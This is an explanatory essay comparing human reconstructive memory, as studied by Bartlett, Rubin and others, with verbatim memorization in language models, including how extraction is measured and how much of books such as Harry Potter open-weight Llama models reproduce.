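# How closely language models' memorization resembles human reconstructive memory, and why it matters

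## What does "memory" mean for people and for language models?

A person who read a novel last year can usually retell the story in their own words. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also summarize a well-known novel. But if a user types in a paragraph from the book, some models will continue with the author's next sentences, word for word or nearly so. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) examines extreme cases, in which a model copies a whole book this way.

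Psychologists describe human memory as reconstructive: people rebuild a text or an event from partial traces and general knowledge, filling the gaps with plausible details. Computer scientists say that a language model has memorized a training text when its internal numbers hold enough information about that text for someone to recover all or part of it. Experiments on human memory go back more than 140 years. Most of the work on memorization in language models is less than ten years old, and the field has borrowed much of its vocabulary from research on human memory. How far the resemblance goes matters in practice because publishers have sued AI companies over what their models contain, and critics cite recitation as evidence that models do not understand what they produce.

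### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on copyright, describes a model as a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. After "once upon a", a model trained on fairy tales will give most of the probability to "time". The numbers that determine these probabilities are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. During training, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

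To generate text, a second procedure picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. If the procedure always takes the most probable token, the same prompt gives the same output. Often it instead draws a token at random, favoring the more probable ones, which is what "sampling" usually means. One prompt can then yield a memorized passage on the first try and something else on the second. Small differences in probability compound over a passage. If the correct next token of a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99 at every step, sampling directly from the model's probabilities will reproduce the passage about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per step, it will do so about 0.5% of the time.

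A language model quotes and invents by the same procedure, which is to produce a probable continuation of the text. If training has fixed an author's wording firmly in the weights, that continuation is the author's sentence, but otherwise it may not be anything the author wrote. The bias toward common text can also affect tasks that don't involve quotation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

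The first long phase of training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Companies then train it further on human preferences and usage policies to get a chat model, which answers questions and declines some requests. They may also add filters that block certain outputs. This further training and filtering make it harder to find out what a model has memorized. The usual method is extraction, or getting the model to output memorized training text. A successful extraction shows memorization, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because the prompt may have been poor, sampling may have produced a different continuation, or the chat model may have declined.

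### Memory in the weights and memory in the context

So far "memory" has meant what a model retains from training. This is memory in the weights, and the model can use it without being given the source text. A model also has memory in the context, which is its current input and includes any text a user has just pasted in. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026), which compares memory in brains and language models, notes that information in the context guides the output without changing the weights. It adds a third kind, external memory, which is a separate store of documents or records that a system can consult. The system typically copies what it finds there into the context.

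Models can look superhuman when tested on their memory for text in their context. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people and nine models ten memory tasks, most of them adapted from psychology. When asked to repeat a string of digits, people managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model, including the small ones, managed strings of twenty. The comparison is a little odd because people saw each digit only briefly and had to remember it, whereas the models' task was more like copying a phone number from a sheet of paper, since the digits stayed in their input.

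How well a model can use a fact can depend on whether the fact is in its weights or its context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, invented celebrities with one-line descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They put these facts into a Gemini model's weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small body of text. The training sentences for the tested celebrities always gave the name first. The fine-tuned model was almost never right when it was given a description and had to choose the matching name from four options. The model was right nearly every time when it had the whole dataset in its context instead.

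This result has limits, because fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, coherent body of knowledge. The fine-tuned model also scored high when the researchers had a model write out inferences from the facts and added them to the training text. So a model can produce the reversed fact from its weights if training supplies enough material for it. Still, anyone who had tested the model only with the facts in its context would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its weights.

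Different kinds of model memory also lose information differently over time. *Route to Remember* (2026) compares ways of giving an AI assistant a memory of a user's earlier sessions. As questions concerned older sessions, memory in the context failed because the old text no longer fit and was dropped entirely. Memory in the weights faded gradually, while retrieval from an external store hardly changed. The fading in the weights was uneven, with a learned habit of declining to answer lasting longer than the content it was meant to protect.

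Much of the research that borrows experiments from psychology concerns only what is in the model's context. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) tests models on facts that exist only in their input. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) likewise compares human memory for events with what a model does with a long input. This work does little to explain why a model can recite a novel that is not in its input. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) also distinguishes a long context window from durable memory.

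### Kinds of human memory

Psychologists also divide human memory, but along different lines. In 1972 Endel Tulving proposed separating episodic memory, of events at a particular time and place, from semantic memory, of words, facts and concepts. Remembering the afternoon you finished *Middlemarch* is episodic, while knowing that George Eliot wrote it is semantic. Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, quote Tulving's description of semantic memory as "a mental thesaurus" and his caution that he spoke of two systems mainly for convenience. According to *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum*, memory researchers came to treat the two as cleanly separate anyway.

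The brain does not cleanly separate memory for events from memory for facts. The patient known as H.M. lost the ability to form new memories of events after surgeons removed tissue from both of his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Duff and colleagues recount an attempt to teach him eight rare English words, among them "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy volunteers reached the learning target in 7.3 trials on average, but H.M. had not learned a single word when the researchers stopped after 20. Later studies found that patients like him can learn some new facts, though slowly and far below the normal level. Duff and colleagues conclude that both kinds of memory need the hippocampus. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* describes recent accounts in which interacting brain networks support both.

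A memorized passage in a language model doesn't fit well into either episodic or semantic memory. It resembles semantic memory because the model doesn't recall an experience of reading it. Salehjahromi and colleagues write that models have no lived episodic memory. But a memorized passage can preserve one particular text in detail, which Tulving's description of semantic memory as a thesaurus was not meant to cover. The closest human case is perhaps a poem that someone knows by heart without remembering when they learned it.

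Memory can also be divided by how it is tested. Recall means producing remembered material, while recognition means judging whether one has met the presented material before. A student who writes out a poem from memory is recalling it, and one who picks its real last line from four candidates is recognizing it. Extracting a passage from a model is a form of recall, usually with a cue, since the prompt often supplies the beginning. A model that fails to reproduce the passage might still assign it a higher probability than a close paraphrase, which is more like recognition.

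How much of the wording a person remembers also varies from one moment to the next. Fuzzy-trace theory, which has been influential in research on false memory, holds that people store two records of an experience in parallel. Verbatim traces keep the surface (spelling, font, the setting of a word), and gist traces keep the meaning. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* (Liu and Brainerd, 2026) gives the example of a list containing "pine", "oak" and "willow". A person later asked whether "maple" was on the list can reject it if they remember the actual words. If they remember only the gist, "the names of a few trees", they may accept it. Verbatim traces become inaccessible sooner than gist traces, so people are more often left with only the gist as time passes.

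In work on language models, "verbatim" has the narrower meaning of output that matches the source word for word, and "near-verbatim" allows a small, counted number of edits. Neither term implies that the model holds a separate verbatim trace of the kind the theory posits for people.

People fill gaps in recall largely from schemas, the organized general knowledge that also shapes what they notice and store. Frederic Bartlett made the idea central to the study of memory with his experiments on retold stories, published in 1932. In a later, simpler demonstration, William Brewer and James Treyens had people wait in an academic's office and then asked them what was in it. Some remembered books, which such offices normally contain but this one did not.

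Schemas affect memory even before recall. *State-Dependent Memory* stresses that people omit, elaborate and infer while taking material in, so what they store is already an interpretation. *Defending the narrative self* reviews the argument that many of the resulting errors come from updating a memory in ways that are useful now. On that view, the errors are not simply faults, and a memory system that never altered anything would not obviously be better.

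### Two meanings of "reconstruct"

Philosophers long assumed that remembering was closer to copying. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* calls this the "xerox model" and traces it to Plato, who compared memory to a block of wax that takes the impression of a seal. Psychologists reject this model when they say that memory reconstructs. According to *Temporal Bell inequalities in cognition* (Waddup, Yearsley and colleagues, 2023), psychologists think recollection is partly faithful retrieval and partly filling in details that people infer from more abstract information.

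In computer science and law, "reconstruction" often means nearly the opposite. For Cooper and Grimmelmann, a model has memorized a text if a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it can be reconstructed from the model by any means. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) uses the word for an attack in which an adversary works back from a published model to its training data. In both uses, reconstruction succeeds when the result closely matches the original, and an invented detail counts as failure. Reconstruction also has a mathematical limit, because if two different datasets would produce exactly the same trained model, nobody can tell from the model alone which one its makers used. For example, the straight line through the points (1,1) and (2,2) also passes through (3,3) and (4,4), so either pair could have produced it.

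The same output can be called reconstruction in two different senses. In its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* showed GPT-4 continuing an article about the city's taxi industry for hundreds of words. The copy is close but not exact. The model wrote "its yellow cabs" where the article has "its signature yellow cabs", and "key initiatives" where the article says the city used the money to fund "priorities". It also left out a passage about $855 million in revenue. A copyright lawyer would call this reconstruction because the model reproduced so much of the article. A psychologist might use the word because "key initiatives" keeps the meaning of "priorities" but changes the wording, much as a person recalling the article might. But one such substitution is weak evidence that the model rebuilt the passage from its meaning, since a model choosing each token by its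 probability could make the same change.

Because of this ambiguity, the claim that "models reconstruct their training data" must be clarified before anyone can agree or disagree with it. It is best to use "reconstructive" only for recall that rebuilds and fills in gaps, and "extraction" for recovering the text itself.

### Four levels of comparison

Two memories can be alike in one respect and not in another, so it helps to say which respect is at issue. Ku and colleagues apply to language models a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry the procedure out. For memory in particular, and for the kinds of evidence that exist, a slightly different division is more useful:

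1. Output. How much comes back, and how close is it to the original?
2. Pattern of errors. When the output is wrong, what replaces the right answer?
3. Conditions of learning and forgetting. How do repetition, delay and later learning change what survives?
4. Mechanism. What happens inside the brain or the model when it stores and retrieves the material?

Perfect reproduction of a text by two systems doesn't show that they share a mechanism. An actor who knows a speech by heart and a photocopier with the script on its glass can both reproduce it without a mistake, but they make different kinds of errors. The actor might say "begin" for "start", while the copier might leave a smudge. The actor also needs weeks of rehearsal and will forget lines after the run ends, whereas the copier needs one pass and stores no text that could be lost.

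Wang and colleagues tried to make their models' memory more human by allowing each model to keep only four short notes on the material and to answer from those notes alone. The models' scores moved closer to people's, but their pattern of forgetting did not always become more human-like. Inferring a shared mechanism from similar behavior is even riskier than inferring similar forgetting from similar scores. Cao and colleagues found several human-like effects but decline to draw conclusions about mechanism, noting that theories of human memory with incompatible assumptions can predict the same results.

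Raccah, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Memory in humans and deep language models*, recommend stating exactly which part of a model should correspond to which part of human memory, and then testing that link. They tried this with data from a 965-word story. One group heard the story and then guessed each word from the ten words before it. A second group guessed without having heard the story, and the difference between the groups measured memory. Hearing the story tended to help more with words to which GPT-2, an early language model, had given a low probability. The relationship was modest, accounting for about 17% of the variation between words. The result concerns only what makes a word memorable to people, and is not evidence that GPT-2 would remember the story in the same way.

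Researchers can test the mechanisms of memory more directly in language models than in people. They can change a model's weights or internal activity, rerun the same prompt and see whether the answer changes. In people, they can sometimes record single neurons during recall, but Salehjahromi and colleagues observe that researchers can rarely manipulate those same neurons afterward. A claim that the two mechanisms match therefore usually compares experimental evidence from the model with correlational evidence from the brain.

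## How exactly do people remember what they read?

The case for reconstructive memory rests heavily on experiments that Frederic Bartlett ran in Cambridge in the 1910s and published in his 1932 book *Remembering*. Hermann Ebbinghaus had earlier tried to study memory in a pure form by learning lists of meaningless syllables, such as SEH and RUP, until he could recite them without error. Bartlett gave people stories to read instead. Wagoner explains in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (2015) that Bartlett thought Ebbinghaus's method left out what was worth studying, because people normally remember by connecting new material to what they already know.

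### Bartlett's experiments

The best known of the stories is "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale of about 330 words. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and some warriors in a canoe invite them to join a raid. One refuses and the other goes. During the fight the warriors say he is wounded, though he feels nothing, and he decides that they are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies. Bartlett picked the tale because it lacks the logical order that educated English readers would expect.

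His volunteers were students, colleagues and other Cambridge residents. They read the story twice at normal speed, then wrote it out about 15 minutes later and again at longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years.

One reader retold *The War of the Ghosts* 20 hours after reading it, keeping most of the plot in about 190 words. In this version, two men from "Edulac" "went fishing", whereas in the original they are from Egulac and hunt seals. One man refuses to go "on the ground of family ties", which shortens his original worry that his relatives don't know where he is. The other man now makes the remark about having no arrows, and the ghosts have become the enemy. Someone is wounded, but not clearly the hero, so his death is left unexplained. The "something black" is still there, though, and the last sentence is nearly identical to the original.

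Other readers made similar changes. More than half had turned "canoes" into "boats" by their second attempt. Readers garbled place names and then left them out. Only one reader in twenty remembered the proper names, and she could still recall two of them ten years later. Readers tended to drop whatever puzzled them or supply a reason for it. One decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, and many took the black thing for the dying man's breath. Some knew they were interpreting, but those who changed seal hunting to fishing seem not to have noticed. Bartlett thought readers began with an overall impression of the story, such as "not English", and built a version that justified it.

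The story changed even more when Bartlett passed it along a chain of people, each of whom read the previous person's version. In one chain, the "something black" became a black thing that rushed from the man's mouth, then a great black thing that flew out, then his soul, then his spirit. By the end, this detail had disappeared and the man simply died.

When the same person retold the story several times, most of the important changes were already in the first version, and later versions followed its outline. In 1955 the psychologist Harry Kay tested how hard that outline is to change. Over six sessions, he read the original aloud again after each attempt so that people could hear their mistakes, but they mostly kept making them. Evidently, hearing a text again isn't enough for people to learn its wording, at least once they have settled on their own version.

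By modern standards, Bartlett's method was loose. He liked to use friends as subjects because he thought knowing them helped him interpret what they wrote. He didn't press them to be accurate, and he printed selected retellings instead of averages. The memory researcher Henry Roediger complained that the book contains "not one true experiment". Wagoner defends the approach, arguing that readers can judge Bartlett's interpretation for themselves when they see whole retellings, which they couldn't do from an average.

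The timing of the tests also matters. In *Experiments on Remembering*, the chapter of his book on the method, Bartlett notes that a story's form quickly becomes fixed if people retell it often, but it may keep changing almost indefinitely if the gaps are long. *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing* (Wheeler and Roediger, 1992) found that people recall more on later tests when the gaps between tests are short, even with Bartlett's story, but forget when the gaps are long.

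A more serious objection was that Bartlett's readers might have knowingly invented material to make a complete story. In 1967 Alan Gauld and Geoffrey Stephenson told people to write down only what they were sure of, and found few errors. But they tested people immediately and counted only extreme departures from the original, so they were likely to find few errors anyway.

Bergman and Roediger answered most of this objection in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (1999). They tested people after 15 minutes and after a week, then retested as many as they could reach after six months. According to Wagoner, some people had strict instructions and others had loose ones, which made a difference on the first test but not a week later. Both groups recalled less over time, and a growing share of what they did recall was seriously distorted. After long delays, they also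 added statements that weren't in the story.

It is less clear how much of the distortion comes from the strangeness of the text. In a 1959 experiment, I. H. Paul added the missing links between events, and people remembered the tale more accurately. They did better still with a story about secretaries. He also found that some people consistently added material to make a story coherent, while others consistently stripped it down. In a later study, students who repeatedly recalled their own first days at university forgot little and made very few errors.

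So Bartlett's story probably exaggerates how much people distort what they read, but that doesn't mean they remember more ordinary stories word for word. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* reports that people tend to summarize longer narratives instead of recalling precise details. When the researchers scrambled the narratives, people recalled much less. They seem to have put the story back together, since what they recalled tended to follow the original order of events rather than the scrambled order they had seen.

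### How wording fades before meaning

The wording of a sentence can become hard to recognize within half a minute. In 1967 Jacqueline Sachs played people recorded passages, stopping each one to test their memory of one sentence. The test sentence was either identical to the one they had heard, different in meaning, or different only in form, for instance passive instead of active. When tested immediately, people were good at noticing both kinds of change. After another 80 syllables of the passage, they still noticed changes of meaning but were close to guessing about changes of form.

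Later experiments supported the same conclusion. In *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, Kuhbandner (2020) calls it conventional wisdom among memory researchers that people quickly forget the exact words of a text and remember only its meaning.

One explanation is that people convert a sentence into its meaning and discard the words. In Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory, people store both but lose access to the words first. On this theory, a reader who can give only the gist of a page may once have been able to recall its wording, and may still have some of it stored.

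Researchers can estimate how much each kind of trace contributes by giving a recognition test under three sets of instructions, a method Liu and Brainerd describe in detail. Suppose people studied the word "sofa". One group must accept only words they studied, a second must accept only new words that resemble studied ones, and a third may accept both. People who remember the actual word will accept "sofa" in the first and third groups but reject it in the second. People who remember only that there was some furniture on the list will find "sofa" familiar and tend to accept it in all three groups. Researchers then fit a statistical model to the acceptance rates to estimate how often people relied on each kind of trace.

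In experiments with a simplified version of this method, repeating the studied words raised the estimate of verbatim memory for them but didn't change the estimate of gist memory. Adding more words from the same category to the list raised the estimate of gist memory. These results are useful evidence that verbatim and gist memory are separate, though they come from lists of single words. For whole texts, the better evidence on repetition comes from texts people know by heart.

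### Texts people know by heart

In a much-quoted passage, Bartlett calls remembering "an imaginative reconstruction" that is "hardly ever really exact". But Ost and Costall point out in *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) that his own book contains plenty of counterexamples, including a Swazi herdsman who could quickly give exact details of past cattle deals. Late in life, Bartlett wrote that he had not meant to rule out literal recall, only to say that it "requires special constricting conditions".

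Those conditions are fairly common. Rubin (1977), in *Very long-term memory for prose and verse*, asked American undergraduates to recall five passages they had learned while growing up, such as the 23rd Psalm and "The Star-Spangled Banner". He had no control over how or how long ago they had learned the passages, or how much they had practiced. The students recalled only parts of the passages, but they recalled those parts exactly, "with no evidence of constructive memory". Fifth and sixth graders showed much the same pattern.

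The students tended to start and stop where a speaker would pause for breath. Without prompts, they recalled the openings best. When Rubin prompted them with small grammatical words, first letters or music, they got further and depended less on the opening. To explain these results, he proposed that people store the wording as a simple chain of short units, each of which brings back the next. If so, a person who couldn't recall the next unit would be stuck until a prompt supplied it. In outline, this is closer to how a language model continues a text than anything in Bartlett's account is.

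Exact recall doesn't always require such a complete record. In *Memorabeatlia* (1990), a study Rubin co-wrote, 76 undergraduates received the titles and first lines of Beatles songs and tried to recall the rest. They produced only 21% of the lines, and were most likely to recall those that a song repeats often or introduces early. But they made very few errors, and these rarely broke a song's rhythm, poetic pattern or theme. The study's explanation is that these constraints work together. When a singer half remembers a line, often only one word fits the beat, the rhyme and the story.

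People who recall a song almost word for word may therefore still be rebuilding some of it, with the song's form keeping the result close to the original. Ordinary prose constrains the wording much less. In "The War of the Ghosts", for example, "boats" fits almost as well as "canoes".

John Basinger's recitation of *Paradise Lost* is one of the closest human counterparts to a language model reproducing a whole book. He began memorizing John Milton's poem in 1993, at age 58, as mental exercise while walking on a treadmill. He typically studied for about an hour a day, often seven lines at a time. Nearly nine years later, he recited the whole poem, 10,565 lines and more than 60,000 words, over three days. He estimated that memorizing it took 3,000 to 4,000 hours.

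Seamon, Punjabi and Busch, in *Memorising Milton's Paradise Lost* (2010), tested him when he was 74. In each trial they gave him two lines from the poem and asked him to recite the next ten. They tested him twice on each of the 12 books, once from the opening and once from near the middle. He hadn't prepared and didn't know what the tests would be. Over the 24 trials he got 88% of the words right. In 11 trials he needed only the two lines, and in the others the researchers prompted him with a few more words.

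Basinger left out an average of 5.25 words per ten lines and altered or added 1.42. This resembles Rubin's pattern of gaps without inventions, but mainly because of two passages, from the middle of Books VII and XI, where he got only 42% and 24% of the words right. Without those two, his omissions fall to 1.73 words per ten lines, not much above his rate of altered or added words. So he usually made few errors of either kind, and when his memory did fail badly, he mainly left words out instead of filling the space with plausible verse.

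He told the researchers afterward that Book VII was the hardest to perform and that he had perhaps practiced the last two books the least. In a filmed performance of the first five books, which he had rehearsed, he got about 98% of the tested words right.

Basinger is a single case, and he estimated his own hours of study. But he doesn't seem to have had an unusual memory to begin with. He forgets names, writes himself reminders and sometimes misplaces his keys. Seamon and colleagues attribute his recall of the poem to long, regular practice and close attention to its meaning.

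### What one reading leaves behind

A person who can't quote a book may still retain some of its wording. Similarly, a language model may have memorized a text even when attempts to extract it fail. Kuhbandner looked for such hidden traces in people with a test that doesn't ask them to produce anything.

Forty-one students read a chapter of 32 short pages (3,772 words) from the German edition of a popular book about the brain and free will. They read it once, to judge how well it taught its subject, and none of them expected a memory test. Kuhbandner then showed them two versions of a page side by side, with one underlined word replaced by a synonym, and asked which version they had read. He chose words that didn't matter to the argument. One choice was between *gegenwärtiges* and *momentanes*, which both mean "current". The students also said whether they knew the answer or were guessing.

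Someone who remembers nothing will be right half the time on such a test by guessing, so the raw scores need correcting. Suppose a reader remembers a share *r* of the words and guesses at the rest. Half of the guesses will be right, so the share of correct answers is *r* + (1 − *r*)/2. Solving for *r* gives twice the share of correct answers, minus one. A raw score of 50% becomes 0%, and 75% becomes 50%.

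Immediately after reading, the corrected figure was 20.9%, meaning the students chose the right page about 60% of the time. After a week it was about 7%, or roughly 54% correct. That is an average of about 8.6 pages out of 16, compared with 8 for tossing a coin.

The immediate result is strong, but the delayed one is weak. The delayed test covered half of the chapter for the first time. For those pages the corrected figure was 7.2%, and pure guessing would produce a result at least that high about 8% of the time, which misses the usual 5% cutoff. That probability fell below the cutoff, to 3.5%, only when Kuhbandner included the other half, and the students had already seen both versions of that half in the first test. He also used a one-sided test, which counts only results in the expected direction. A two-sided test would have roughly doubled the 3.5% and missed the cutoff.

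Kuhbandner puts more weight on the answers that students called guesses. After correction, these showed memory for 9.8% of the words immediately and 9.3% a week later, and he concludes that this unconscious memory didn't fade. But each figure only just passes the one-sided test. The immediate test covered only the first half of the chapter, so if that half was easier to remember, the comparison could hide some forgetting. He acknowledges this and says the finding needs further support.

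Even if the delayed effect is real, it concerns people choosing between two words with the whole page in front of them. It gives no reason to think they could have written the page out, and Kuhbandner says that such memories wouldn't help anyone answer an open-ended question. He cites an earlier experiment, though, in which people heard short passages once, without trying to learn them, and reproduced some of the original sentence structure when they reported what they had heard, so people can evidently mix retelling and quoting in the same short account.

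### When people recall words and when they recall gist

Adults who read ordinary prose once, for its content, normally remember the gist and a few exact words. They remember more of the wording if they are tested immediately or only have to choose between two versions. They summarize and explain more when the delay is longer and when the text is longer or stranger.

To remember a text word for word for months or years, people usually have to repeat it many times in a setting where the exact words matter, as when they learn a prayer, an anthem or a part in a play. Reciting the text oneself probably matters too, since Kay's listeners heard their story repeatedly without correcting their versions of it. Rhythm, rhyme and a good cue also help. There may be rare exceptions. Kuhbandner retells a report that the savant Kim Peek read Tom Clancy's *The Hunt for Red October* in 85 minutes and could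 quote several passages four months later.

These conditions affect which comparisons with language models are fair. A model that recites a famous psalm, which appears many times in its training text, should be compared with someone who learned the psalm as a child. A model that recalls a document that appeared only once is better compared with the readers in Bartlett's and Kuhbandner's experiments. The test should match too, because a model prompted with a whole paragraph has an easier task than Basinger, who had two lines to start from, or Bartlett's readers, who had a blank sheet of paper.

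People also make different mistakes when retelling a story than when reciting a text they know by heart. They replace and reorder parts of a story and add explanations, often without noticing. When reciting, they more often stop or leave something out. A fluent passage with a few changed words could come from either kind of recall, so it is harder to interpret than a gap.

Memorizing a long text word for word also takes people a lot of time. Basinger learned about 20 words of *Paradise Lost* per hour, by his own lower estimate.

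## How much text can language models reproduce word for word?

The standard test of a language model's memorization resembles the one that John Basinger took on *Paradise Lost*, except that the cue is longer, the answer is shorter, and the model gets no help when it is stuck. The test is also quick enough to run on every page of a book, so researchers can map what a model has memorized far more thoroughly than they could with Basinger.

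### The standard test

A researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens from the model's training data and prompts the model with the first 50, called the prefix. The model then generates 50 more, always choosing the most probable next token. If these exactly match the second half of the passage, called the target, the passage counts as extracted. Fifty tokens is about 37 English words, so the model has to reproduce one long sentence or two shorter ones without error.

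Nicholas Carlini and colleagues first showed in 2021 that large language models can reproduce parts of their training data word for word, according to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026). In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues credit the prefix-and-target test to papers by Lee and colleagues (2022) and Carlini and colleagues (2023). AI companies have since used the test in the reports they publish with new models.

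The test suits base models. A chat model given half a paragraph of a novel may comment on it instead of continuing it, so testing one requires a different procedure.

Even for base models, the standard test is strict, because one wrong punctuation mark counts as a failure. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Llama 1 13B, an early model from Meta, was tested on the passage near the end of *The Great Gatsby* that begins "They were careless people". It continued the passage correctly up to the last punctuation mark, where it produced an ellipsis instead of a period. Yet the original text was almost as probable, at 14.3% against 14.8% for the version with the ellipsis.

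### From yes or no to a probability

In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring the probability of the exact target directly. It is the product of the probabilities of the target's tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first target token given the prefix, *p*₂ is the probability of the second token given the prefix and the first token, and so on. Researchers run the model once over the whole passage and read off the probability it gives to the correct token at each position, so they don't have to generate any text.

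If someone samples from the same prefix *n* times, each sample fails to reproduce the passage with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the exact passage at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p* is 0.01. For a 50-token target, that is a typical probability of about 0.91 per token, since 0.91 multiplied by itself 50 times is roughly 0.01. The chance that the passage has appeared is 50% after 69 samples and 95% after about 300. The standard test could easily miss this passage because it generates only one continuation. If a million users each sent the model the same prefix, about 10,000 of them would get the passage back word for word.

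Researchers still have to decide how large *p* must be before they call a passage extracted. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 0.001, or one attempt in a thousand. This threshold is hard to reach by accident. A token that isn't the model's first choice can't have a probability above one half, and ten halves multiplied together come to slightly less than 0.001. So at least 41 of the 50 target tokens must be the model's first choice.

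### Allowing a few edits

The probability of an exact copy still leaves out copies with trivial differences. To include these, researchers use edit distance, the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They add up the probabilities of all continuations within, say, five edits of the target.

Adding up the probabilities of all the near-copies is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace at most two tokens in a 50-token passage, and most of them are nonsense. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that keeps only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the final ones that are within five edits of the original. The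 search may miss some near-copies, so the total is a minimum. For the *Gatsby* passage, the probability of a near-copy was at least 71.6%, about five times the probability of the exact wording.

They also tried the different measures on 10,000 Wikipedia passages with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose makers have published its training data. The standard test extracted 0.61% of the passages. Switching to probabilities raised the figure to 1.42%, and also allowing five edits raised it to 2.57%. The choice of measure can change the result fourfold, so figures from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies use the same measure.

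For some passages the difference is much larger. With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, allowing five edits brought 1,606 more passages over the threshold, and 1,289 of these had an exact probability of zero. The exact probability can be zero because the calculation assumes that the model samples only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so a single token outside that list rules out the exact passage. Some of these passages had a probability over 0.85 of being reproduced within five edits. A test for exact copies would miss them, even though the model would produce a very close copy in most attempts.

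The edits mostly involved spelling, punctuation and minor syntax. Allowing a single edit, for a space after a dash, gave one passage a probability of 0.777. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from several editions of the novel. These edits bear little resemblance to the changes Bartlett's readers made, such as turning a seal hunt into a fishing trip. But a measure that allows at most five edits would not detect that kind of retelling, so the contrast partly reflects what the researchers chose to count.

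### Books in open-weight models

Calculating these probabilities requires access to the model itself. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the calculation. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues did this for 14 such models and 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used for training. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including very popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

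They started a new 100-token passage every ten characters, which makes about 27,000 overlapping tests for a short novel like *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted target. At the 0.001 threshold, coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96% for Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024. The model had also memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

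But most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage, even for Llama 3.1 70B, which had the highest coverage overall. The table compares *Harry Potter* with Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim* at three stricter thresholds. Both books were in the training data of all three models.

| Model | Book | *p* at least 1% | *p* at least 10% | *p* at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
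| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Larger models generally memorized more than smaller ones, and newer Llama models more than older ones of the same size. But models of similar size also differed. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49%, compared with 4% to 6% for two similarly sized models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Memorization can also vary within a book. In Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the seven largest models had all memorized the same two areas, which contain famous quotations that many websites repeat.

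Mark Lemley, a law professor who co-wrote the study, had expected to find a low level of copying, around one or two percent. In *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*, Understanding AI's report on an earlier version of the study, he said the amount of variation was the first thing that surprised him.

High coverage doesn't show that a model can recite a book from beginning to end. The coverage test gives the model 50 tokens of the book's real text before each target, so anyone running it needs a copy of the book. To see how far Llama 3.1 70B could get without a copy, the researchers gave it the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had a program search for the most probable continuation, 50 tokens at a time. The program fed the model's own output back in and gradually dropped the oldest text. After the first 3,000 tokens, the input contained nothing from the real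 book. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program supplied the next chapter heading.

The result was a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in formatting, and the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph. The method uses no random sampling, so it produces the same text every time.

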